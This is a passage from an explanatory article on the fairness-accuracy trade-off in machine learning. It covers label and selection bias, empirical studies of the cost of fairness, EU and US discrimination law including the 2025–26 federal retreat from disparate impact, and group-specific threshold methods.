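| Middling | 30 | 21 | 21 | 14 |
| Weak | 40 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A model trained for accuracy on these records selects the strong and middling applicants from A. From B it selects only the strong ones, because fewer than half of the middling ones count as qualified. Adding B's middling applicants achieves demographic parity with the smallest loss of accuracy, as measured against the records.

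| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 60 | 30 | 48 (24%) | 48 (24%) |
| With demographic parity | 60 | 60 | 50 (25%) | 36 (18%) |

Parity lowers accuracy by one percentage point when measured against the records, but raises true accuracy by six. An employer using a penalty would need a fairness weight above about 0.03 to get the second model, even though that model is better on true accuracy alone.

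However, the correction depends on the numbers. If 18 of the middling applicants in each group were qualified instead of 21, the employer could reach parity by selecting the middling applicants from both groups or from neither. The records would show 55 mistakes either way, so the objective would not favour either option. The true number of mistakes would be 42 if the employer selected them and 54 if it did not, compared with 48 without the constraint.

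### Experiments with known bias

Employers rarely know the true labels, so researchers create the bias themselves. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated artificial data in which being qualified did not depend on group, then corrupted some of the labels and trained several classifiers. One was trained with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the original labels, and this advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias.

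Wick and colleagues then used the COMPAS criminal records, treating the recorded outcomes as true and adding label bias. The results were similar when they selected test data with equal base rates. When they kept the difference in base rates, enforcing parity reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they had added a lot of label bias.

Assuming equal base rates makes a result in favour of parity more likely. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that accuracy does not improve automatically, since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and its reviewers liked the ideas but found the experiments lacking.

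Wick and colleagues also tested selection bias, which arises when the data leave out some kinds of people more than others. They made positive examples rarer in the disadvantaged group's training data. The ordinary classifier then treated that group unfairly, while the one with the penalty overcorrected and treated the other group unfairly. Computing the penalty on separate, representative data, which didn't need labels, kept selection rates nearly equal.

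### Matching the constraint to the bias

Favier and colleagues explain the difference mathematically by imagining a fair world in which both groups have the same base rate, then asking what a biased process does to data from it. Label bias changes the recorded outcomes but not the people in the data. A model's selection gap is therefore the same in the records as in the fair world, so a penalty on that gap has the right target.

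Selection bias changes who is in the data, so even the right model can appear to select groups at different rates. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In each group, 40 of the 50 applicants with strong results are qualified, as are 10 of the 50 with weak results. The right model selects everyone with strong results, which is half of each group. If half of the qualified people in B are missing from the data, 30 applicants with strong results and 45 with weak results remain. The right model then selects 40% of B in the data, compared with 50% of A. If the employer closes this gap by also selecting some of B's applicants with weak results, the adjusted model will select about 58% of B when it is used on all applicants.

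Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this for average probabilities. In their experiments on artificial data, adversarial training performed best overall against label bias but put one group at a disadvantage under selection bias. Based on their theory, they expected reweighting the training data to correct selection bias, but it performed worse than that, and they could not fully explain why.

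They offer a partial test for label bias. Let r be the share of a group recorded as qualified, m₁ the highest recorded chance of being qualified for any type of applicant in the group, and m₀ the highest recorded chance of being unqualified. If label bias alone distorted a world with equal base rates, the true base rate p must satisfy, for every group,

1 − (1 − r)/m₀ ≤ p ≤ r/m₁

In the hiring example, p must be between 46% and 60% for group A and between 29% and 60% for group B. These ranges overlap, so label bias could explain the records. But the records could be correct, with only 36 qualified people in B, and then parity really would lower accuracy by one percentage point. The test can therefore rule out label bias but not confirm it. It also requires exact probabilities and assumes that label errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome.

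The same bias can distort other metrics. In the hiring example, the model with parity satisfies equalised odds in reality, but its false positive rate in the records is 44% in B and 26% in A, because 16 qualified people it selects from B count as mistakes. Enforcing equalised odds on these records would therefore push the employer away from the better model.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that outline objects in images. When the researchers raised label corruption in one dataset from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

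### How large is the cost in practice?

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy is lost when models are made fairer, in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth uses public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

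| Setting | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Serious violation within a year | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| School support, El Salvador | Dropping out | 10,000 | Pupils old for their year and others |
| School crowdfunding, US | Project not funded within four months | 1,000 | School poverty |

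Ghani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained models on past data, chose a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates, and tested the result on later data. Before the adjustment, the higher rate exceeded the lower by 50% in the Kansas setting and by as much as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment removed most of these differences and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. With only five to ten test periods per setting, that alone would be weak evidence that precision was unaffected, but the changes were also too small to matter much in practice. Ghani told the university that it is possible to have both fairness and accuracy.

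Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps to explain this. If a programme has 500 places and many more people at high risk, it can swap people near the threshold with little loss of precision. Replacing 20 people with 20 others whose risk is five percentage points lower loses one correct selection on average, or 0.2 percentage points of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where resources are less limited, or where the data predict outcomes much better for one group than for another.

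The small loss of accuracy also depended on the method. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tried Zafar and colleagues' training constraint in the same four settings. It reduced the gap only slightly in three of them and widened it in the fourth. The constraint applied at the model's original threshold, but the programmes had to move that threshold to fill a fixed number of places. These studies therefore show that true positive rates can be equalised with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that a fairness term can achieve this.

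Adjusting thresholds is not always reliable either. Narla (2026) tested it in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending and healthcare, in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. The adjustment reduced the selection gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. All five failures with large gaps reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on separate data.

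*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared many ordinary models trained on the same data. Disparate impact, a measure of how unequally a model's decisions fall on different groups, often differed by about 20% between the best and worst models. Accuracy almost always differed by less than 5%, so choosing the least unequal model usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest exception was random forest models trained on mortgage data, where that choice might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

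Sometimes a system is so inaccurate that accuracy and fairness can improve together. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied property tax assessments using 26 million US home sales. Assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. If they value a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.9% of the other's. In simulations, adding information about properties usually made assessments more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. These gains came from better data rather than a fairness term, and a trade-off may remain once no better data or models are available.

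### Is the trade-off a myth?

In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the law professor Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off, because accuracy always depends on what someone has chosen to predict. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but its model may predict who resembles current employees. A fairness measure that makes the model worse at predicting resemblance may make it better at identifying good employees. Cofone thinks talk of an inevitable trade-off protects companies that would rather not change their systems.

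The hiring example supports this argument, but another of Cofone's arguments is weaker. He says that metrics such as equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because they are themselves about accuracy. But these metrics require only that error rates be equal across groups, so a developer can meet them by making predictions worse for one group, as the court and cancer examples showed.

The case for a real trade-off is strongest when the labels are correct. In the diabetes example, demographic parity would have denied some Asian Americans a useful test and given some White Americans an unnecessary one. Choosing a better target would not prevent this unless the survey was wrong about who had diabetes. Wick and colleagues accept that enforcing parity can reduce accuracy when the groups really differ. Cofone's argument therefore means that we can't assume a trade-off in every case, but someone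 still has to find out each time whether the labels are wrong, and for whom.

### Before or after seeing the curve

If there is a real trade-off, someone has to choose a point on it. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares two ways of searching for models, which she calls biased and unbiased, though the terms do not refer to bias against people. In a biased search, the developer gives the objectives priorities before training, for example by setting a fairness weight or a ceiling on the gap. An unbiased search looks for models along the Pareto front without setting priorities, and a decision-maker can then choose among them.

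One unbiased method adjusts the model's parameters so that error and unfairness both fall, and stops when no small adjustment improves both. It repeats this from many random starting points and discards any model that another one beats. Champion cites Liu and Vicente, who compared such a method with the covariance constraint on the Adult data. Their method found better models along parts of the front when the sensitive trait was gender, and the constraint found better models along parts of it when the trait was race.

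Champion concludes that model quality does not determine which search to use, so the choice has to depend on other values. A search with fixed priorities is faster if the bank needs only one model. Mapping the whole front gives finer control over the final choice and makes the front easier to update as new data arrive. Developers can also postpone the final choice in simpler ways. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016) describes a method that lets them adjust the balance between error and bias after training, without fixing a weight first.

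Both approaches require a value judgement. A bank that sets λ in advance has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap before it knows how much it would lose, while a bank that maps the front first makes that decision knowing the apparent loss. Suppose that reducing the gap from 30 points to 10 adds one point of error, and reducing it from 10 to 5 adds another four. Champion notes that decision-makers without clear preferences may favour the "knee" of the curve, here a gap of 10 points, because error rises much faster beyond it. But the position of the knee depends only on how much error each reduction adds, not on how much the remaining gap matters to the people affected. A bank that had promised to limit the gap to five points before training would find it harder to stop at 10.

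Mapping the front also does not correct biased labels. In the hiring example, the employer's own curve would show parity lowering accuracy by one point, when it actually raises it by six. Wei and Niethammer suggested letting a regulator choose a model from the front, but a regulator who relied on the employer's records would see the same false loss of accuracy.

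## Does the law require a fairness term, or forbid it?

Discrimination law limits which point on the curve a bank or employer may choose. Neither EU nor US law requires a fairness term in the training objective or names a metric that every model must meet. A fairness term can help an organisation comply, but some ways of closing a gap are themselves legally risky in both places.

### European courts judge case by case

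EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, Lufthansa used to hire only pilots taller than 1.65 metres, which excluded more women than men. A German court heard a case about this rule in 2016.

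Fairness metrics mostly concern indirect discrimination. To train a model to avoid it, a developer would have to specify whom to compare and how large a gap is illegal. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed European court decisions and found that judges decide both questions case by case.

Whether there is a gap can depend on the comparison group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to a company, 80 of the men and 30 of the women meet the minimum requirements, and the company interviews 40 men and 15 women. It has interviewed 20% of the men and 15% of the women who applied, but half of the qualified applicants of each sex. Wachter and colleagues think a claimant could even argue for using worldwide statistics in a case about a job at Amazon.

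Courts also disagree about which facts can stand in for a protected trait. The EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not show ethnicity, in a Danish case about extra identification required from some foreign-born car-loan applicants. Sweden's Labour Court was less strict in a case about a language requirement for a job. It accepted that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found it justified.

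Judges rarely say how large a gap must be, and instead use phrases such as "considerably more" women than men, or "far more". In one of the few cases that give a figure, the Court of Justice found discrimination where 80% of the people affected were women. Even then, an organisation can defend its rule by giving a good enough reason for it.

Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and valuable, and warn that fixing a metric in code would shift decisions from judges to developers. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "the Law is not a Decision Tree". But flexibility has drawbacks. *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that people who suspect discrimination can seldom examine the model or its training data, and that law built around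 individual cases is hard to apply when designing a system.

### A statistic for judges

When European judges have used statistics, they have relied on two tests. Let D be the protected group's share of the people whom a rule disadvantages, and A its share of the people whom the rule favours. Wachter and colleagues write the tests as

demographic disparity: D > A

negative dominance: D > 50% > A

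Demographic disparity is a failure of demographic parity, since a group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the selected exactly when its selection rate is lower than everyone else's. Negative dominance comes from early cases about women, who are half the population, and it protects minorities poorly. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees denies all ten Black employees a bonus. If it also denies ten white employees a bonus, Black employees are only half of those denied, and the company passes the negative dominance test. Under the demographic disparity test, a disparity would remain until all 100 white employees had been denied a bonus too.

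Wachter and colleagues recommend a refined version of the first test, conditional demographic disparity, which compares only people who share some relevant attributes R:

D_R > A_R

They illustrate it with famous graduate admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley. The table gives the numbers for six departments.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admitted (A) | Women's share of rejected (D) |
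|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | 60% of 520 | 68% of 25 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 | 63% | 66% |
| 4 | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 | 64% | 68% |
| 6 | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 | 52% | 47% |
| All | 44% of 2,651 | 30% of 1,835 | 32% | 46% |

Overall, women make up a much larger share of rejected applicants than of admitted ones, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within departments, the gap is small or favours women. When the departments are averaged, weighted by number of applicants, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

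The answer therefore depends on what goes into R. Comparing applicants within departments takes the number of places in each department as given, although a university could disadvantage women by giving fewer places to the subjects they prefer. The bank in the earlier example, which scored everyone by neighbourhood to avoid lending to Black applicants, would show no disparity if applicants were compared within neighbourhoods. Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to choose R and to decide how large a gap is illegal.

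They also want the statistic to show how large a gap is, not just whether it is statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant but would hardly matter in practice.

Wachter and colleagues intend the statistic as evidence. They want systems to produce it routinely, as an "early warning system" for developers and judges. A developer could turn it into a constraint, but would then have to choose R and the permitted gap before any court had considered the case.

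### Metrics that preserve bias

In a later paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness metrics into two classes. A metric is "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity belong to this class. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a perfect copy of the labels can still violate it.

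In the earlier hiring example, managers had recorded 54 applicants from group A and 36 from group B as qualified, although the groups were equally good. A model that copied these records exactly would make no measurable errors in either group, so it would satisfy equalised odds while selecting 54% of A and 36% of B. Under EU law, a gap like that could be enough to require the employer to justify its model. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, not just at treating everyone by the same rule, so they recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people.

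The choice between the two classes is harder than their names suggest, because forcing equal selection rates can harm patients when the labels are correct, as they are in the diabetes example.

Closing a gap can also raise a legal problem in Europe. EU law allows "positive action" (measures that favour a disadvantaged group), but the Court of Justice has been strict about it. Some lawyers have described fairness interventions as positive action, which would make them harder to defend. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, argue that this is often a mistake, because it treats the uncorrected model as neutral. If that model already discriminates, correcting it is a way of obeying the law. This argument works better for an employer that can show its records undervalue women than for one that adds a penalty without knowing why the gap exists.

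### Treatment and impact in US law

The two US theories of discrimination roughly match the European ones. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages one group without an adequate business reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required high-school diplomas for jobs that did not need them.

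An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can end up committing disparate treatment. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and discarded the results, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of race. But it also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

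Developers can use the same distinction to defend a fairness term. A bank that uses race only in training chooses one model before anyone applies and scores every applicant by the same rule, which looks like designing the test in advance. Group-specific thresholds look more like changing the results. If the bank approves applicants from group A above a 60% chance of repaying and those from group B above 40%, someone from A with a 50% chance can show that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical applicant from B.

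Some statutes and regulations rule out such thresholds more directly. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. In lending, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rules Ban Lenders from Discouraging Credit Apps by Bias*, age is the only protected trait a credit scoring system may use as a variable.

The analogy with test design is open to dispute, and *Ricci* was not about machine learning. A critic can reply that a bank that picks a model for its effect on racial groups has still acted because of race. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, since some networks trained with a penalty infer people's groups from other features. Lipton and colleagues showed that a model without access to group membership may favour the wrong people within a group, so the legally safer method can produce worse decisions.

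### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Disparate-impact cases traditionally proceed in three steps. The claimant shows that a rule has unequal effects, and the defendant gives a business reason for it. The claimant may then show that another rule, called a less discriminatory alternative, would have served the same purpose with less inequality. Lenders can look for such alternatives before anyone sues by training many models and comparing their accuracy and disparity.

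Suppose a lender varies the fairness weight and gets the models below. AUC measures how well each model ranks borrowers, and the selection ratio is the lower group approval rate divided by the higher one.

| Fairness weight | AUC | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current model) | 0.780 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.778 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.772 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.751 | 90% |

A lender should choose the second model if it accepts a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC, and the third if it accepts up to 0.010. This is the reversed problem of Zafar and colleagues, with the tolerance in place of their γ. US law sets no numerical value for this tolerance.

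A lender can also search for a model with less disparate impact without using a fairness term, by changing the model's inputs or retraining it from different random starts. These changes can alter disparate impact much more than accuracy. With or without a fairness term, the lender should check the chosen model on fresh data, because the best score among many models on one data set is partly due to chance.

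The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, has run such searches itself. In the January 2025 issue of *Supervisory Highlights*, it reported that its examiners had used open-source debiasing software on lenders' credit scoring models. The first results suggested that alternative models could meaningfully reduce disparities with comparable predictive performance. But the law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the online lender Upstart until 2024, could not agree with the company on whether a less discriminatory model performed well enough to be a real alternative.

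US credit rules also restrict when lenders can collect data on protected traits, so outside mortgage lending a lender usually has to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Any errors in those estimates carry over into the measured disparity.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The legal pressure to run these searches has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, because equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect depends on which rules agencies change and how courts interpret the statutes behind those rules.

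| Field | Federal action | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department rule, December 2025 | Disparate-impact provisions withdrawn |
| Housing | Housing department proposal, January 2026 | Not final in late April 2026 |
| Credit | CFPB rule, April 2026 | In effect from 21 July 2026, with lawsuits pending |

The law has changed most in credit. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amends the regulation that implements the main federal law against discrimination in lending. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

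The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. These programmes had given lenders a lawful way to offer credit to a disadvantaged group on separate terms. The CFPB's summary does not forbid a fairness term in training, but a lender that uses one can no longer cite the regulation's effects test as its reason.

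On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Housing law is harder for an agency to change, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations, but the proposal was not final when Lehman (2026) analysed it on 27 April in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Withdrawing the regulations would leave courts to decide such claims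 without them. A mortgage lender therefore still has a federal reason to look for less discriminatory models, and a much stronger one than a credit card company has. Settlements can also impose numerical targets, as Meta's did for housing ads.

Other departments have followed the order. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* describes the Justice Department's rule. The health department dropped disparate impact in 2026, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), and the education department did the same that year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

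### States that moved the other way

Some states still enforce the older standard, and New Jersey has strengthened it. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and other areas, as Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending.

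On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block that rule. According to the association's complaint, as reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the rule lets claimants rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, does not require them to show that a gap is large, and in lending cases can leave the lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. It argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

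That dilemma is real for a lender considering separate thresholds by race. It is weaker for a lender that compares several models and applies the chosen model to everybody, because an applicant's race does not affect the decision on their application. The lender would still have used racial statistics to choose the model, and a court might object to that. No judge had ruled on the association's claims when Romero wrote.

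### Using sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Whichever metric they choose, European developers need to know who belongs to each ethnic or religious group to measure a gap between them. EU data protection law generally forbids processing such information without a specific legal ground. The restriction also covers health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not sex or age, so a team can more easily train a model to reduce a gender gap than an ethnic one.

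The EU's AI Act has an exception for correcting bias, and a 2026 amendment widened it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) inserted a new Article 4a, which has applied since 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists its main conditions for high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring and hiring models:

- processing the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias
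- synthetic or anonymised data must not be enough for the purpose
- the developer must limit reuse of the data and keep it secure
- the developer must delete the data once the bias has been corrected

The amendment also extends the exception to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A penalty computed from people's ethnicity during training would seem to fit the purpose of correcting bias, if the developer can meet the conditions. The exception permits the use of sensitive data, but it does not specify a metric or oblige applicants to supply the data.

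The act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them, again without naming a metric. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028.

The duty to delete may make later bias checks harder. A model that looked balanced in development can favour a different group once it is in use, as happened in the Amsterdam pilot. To check for this, a developer that had deleted its data on ethnicity would need to collect it again and show again that doing so was strictly necessary.

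## Is it better to train for accuracy and set thresholds afterwards?

A bank that wants a smaller gap between groups can train its model for accuracy alone, check that the scores are calibrated in each group, and then choose a threshold for each group that produces the gap it wants. This is the main form of post-processing, and Hardt and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as equal opportunity. Choosing the thresholds requires only people's scores, groups and outcomes, so the method works with any model that produces a score.

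### Choosing thresholds from a curve

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold on a set of scores. At a very high threshold the bank approves nobody, and both rates are zero. As it lowers the threshold, both rates rise until it approves everybody and both are 100%. Better scores give a curve that runs closer to the top left corner. The AUC is the area under this curve.

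Hardt and colleagues draw a ROC curve for each group, plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the bank needs points at the same height on both curves, and it searches for the height at which mistakes cost least. Each point corresponds to an ordinary threshold. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point, and the curves may meet only at the two ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody.

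Randomising some decisions gets round this. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default. The best threshold for B approves 70 of the good borrowers and 25 of the bad ones. The scores are more informative in A:

| Score band in group A | Would repay | Would default | Decision under equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 10 | Approve |
| Second | 30 | 10 | Toss a coin |
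| Third | 10 | 20 | Toss a coin |
| Lowest | 10 | 60 | Reject |

Approving the top two bands in A would give a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Both are better than B's rates, so this violates equalised odds. With the coin toss, the bank approves on average 70 good borrowers and 25 bad ones in A, as in B. Compared with approving the top two bands, ten fewer good borrowers in A get a loan and five more bad ones do, while nobody in B gains.

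The bank can move a group anywhere below its own curve by varying the thresholds and the odds, but it can't move the group above that curve. Equalised odds requires a point that every group can reach, so the group with the least informative scores limits the error rates the bank can achieve for all groups.

Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost for 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial and ethnic groups. They assumed that a lender profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

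| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. It also made loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers in all four groups.

### Why a fairness term cannot do better in theory

For several metrics, the best possible model under a fairness term is just an accurate model with a different threshold for each group. The bank's objective, error + λ × gap, shows why. Suppose there are N applicants, half from each group, and the approval rate is higher in A. Approving one more person from A, with a chance p of repaying, changes the expected error by (1 − 2p)/N and widens the selection gap by 2/N. The objective falls if

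1 − 2p + 2λ < 0, which means p > 0.5 + λ

For someone from B, approval narrows the gap, so the condition for approval is p > 0.5 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. As long as A still has the higher approval rate, a model that minimised this objective perfectly would make the same decisions as an ordinary model with those two thresholds.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove a general version that also covers banks that do not know an applicant's group. Let q be the probability, judging by the applicant's file, that the applicant belongs to A. In this example the best rule is then to approve if

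p > 0.5 + λ × (2q − 1)

With λ = 0.1, an applicant with q = 0.9 needs a 58% chance of repaying, and one with q = 0.2 needs 44%. The bank can train one ordinary model to estimate p and another to estimate q, and it can change λ later without retraining either. On a small set of German credit records, this approach was generally competitive with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that group-specific thresholds are also optimal for a court that weighs the crimes it prevents against the cost of detention, whether it must satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about replacing weaker candidates with stronger ones.

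Suppose, for example, that a court must keep false positive rates equal across groups. It detains ten people with a 20% risk of reoffending and releases others from the same group with a 60% risk. Eight of the ten would not have reoffended. The court could release all ten and detain 20 of the higher-risk people instead, eight of whom would not have reoffended. The group's false positive rate stays the same, but the court now detains 12 future reoffenders instead of two. Any rule that is not a threshold allows a swap like this, and the argument still holds if the court tolerates a small gap between the groups' rates.

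*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) extends the theory to equal opportunity and to sensitive traits with more than two values. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers several sensitive traits at once and shows that training with suitably weighted errors reaches the same optimum. Predictive parity is an exception because its optimal model may reject the strongest applicants.

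Even the optimal thresholds for meeting a fairness metric can lead to more violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 defendants in Broward County, assuming that the court detains 30% of them. They estimated that, compared with a single threshold, demographic parity would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equal false positive rates would increase it by 7%. Under demographic parity, 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom a single threshold would have released. These estimates use arrests to measure crime, so any bias in whom the police arrest would also affect the estimates.

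The proofs also assume that the scores are exactly right. Hardt and colleagues show that for equalised odds and equal opportunity, small errors in the scores do limited damage. They measure the error by d, the largest difference between the bank's scores and perfect scores in the share of people above any threshold, within any combination of group and outcome. If the loss from a mistake is at most 1, the average loss per person from the adjusted decisions is at most 2√2 × d higher than from the best possible ones. For d = 0.01, that is about 0.028.

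### Eleven thousand models

Hundreds of papers have proposed methods as better than separate thresholds, even though separate thresholds may be nearly optimal. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, attribute the apparent improvements to two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually adjusted thresholds until the gap was exactly zero, while allowing their own methods to leave a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. They had also started from different underlying models, so a new method might do better only because its scores were better.

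Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring the gap. Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a 20-point gap, while a model trained for fairness has 80% and a 5-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are less useful than the first model's. One can then adjust the first model's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points and compare the two directly.

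They trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from US census surveys and covered income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The sixth came from a survey of about 49,000 people's use of medical care. They used each census dataset for two tasks, one comparing four racial groups and the other only the two largest, which made 11 tasks including the medical survey. They measured the gap in equalised odds as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

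For each task, Cruz and Hardt ran 20 combinations of methods, 50 times each, with different settings. Four were ordinary models: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The rest combined these with two methods that alter the data, the two versions of reductions, and FairGBM, which builds a constraint into gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all the models on validation data and picked the most accurate, regardless of its gap. They then adjusted its thresholds to meet each of a range of permitted gaps and compared the results with all the original models on test data.

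In all 11 tasks, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while both versions of reductions took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model. FairGBM added little training time, so in-processing is not always slow.

Developers may still have reason to use fairness methods during training. In the tests with four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method on three of the five census datasets. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped some of these methods produce better scores. Even so, setting thresholds afterwards gave the best gap.

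With two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and moving house already had gaps below one percentage point, so there was hardly anything to correct in those tests. The medical survey was much smaller, and its results were the least certain. Cruz and Hardt did not test adversarial training or penalties such as MinDiff.

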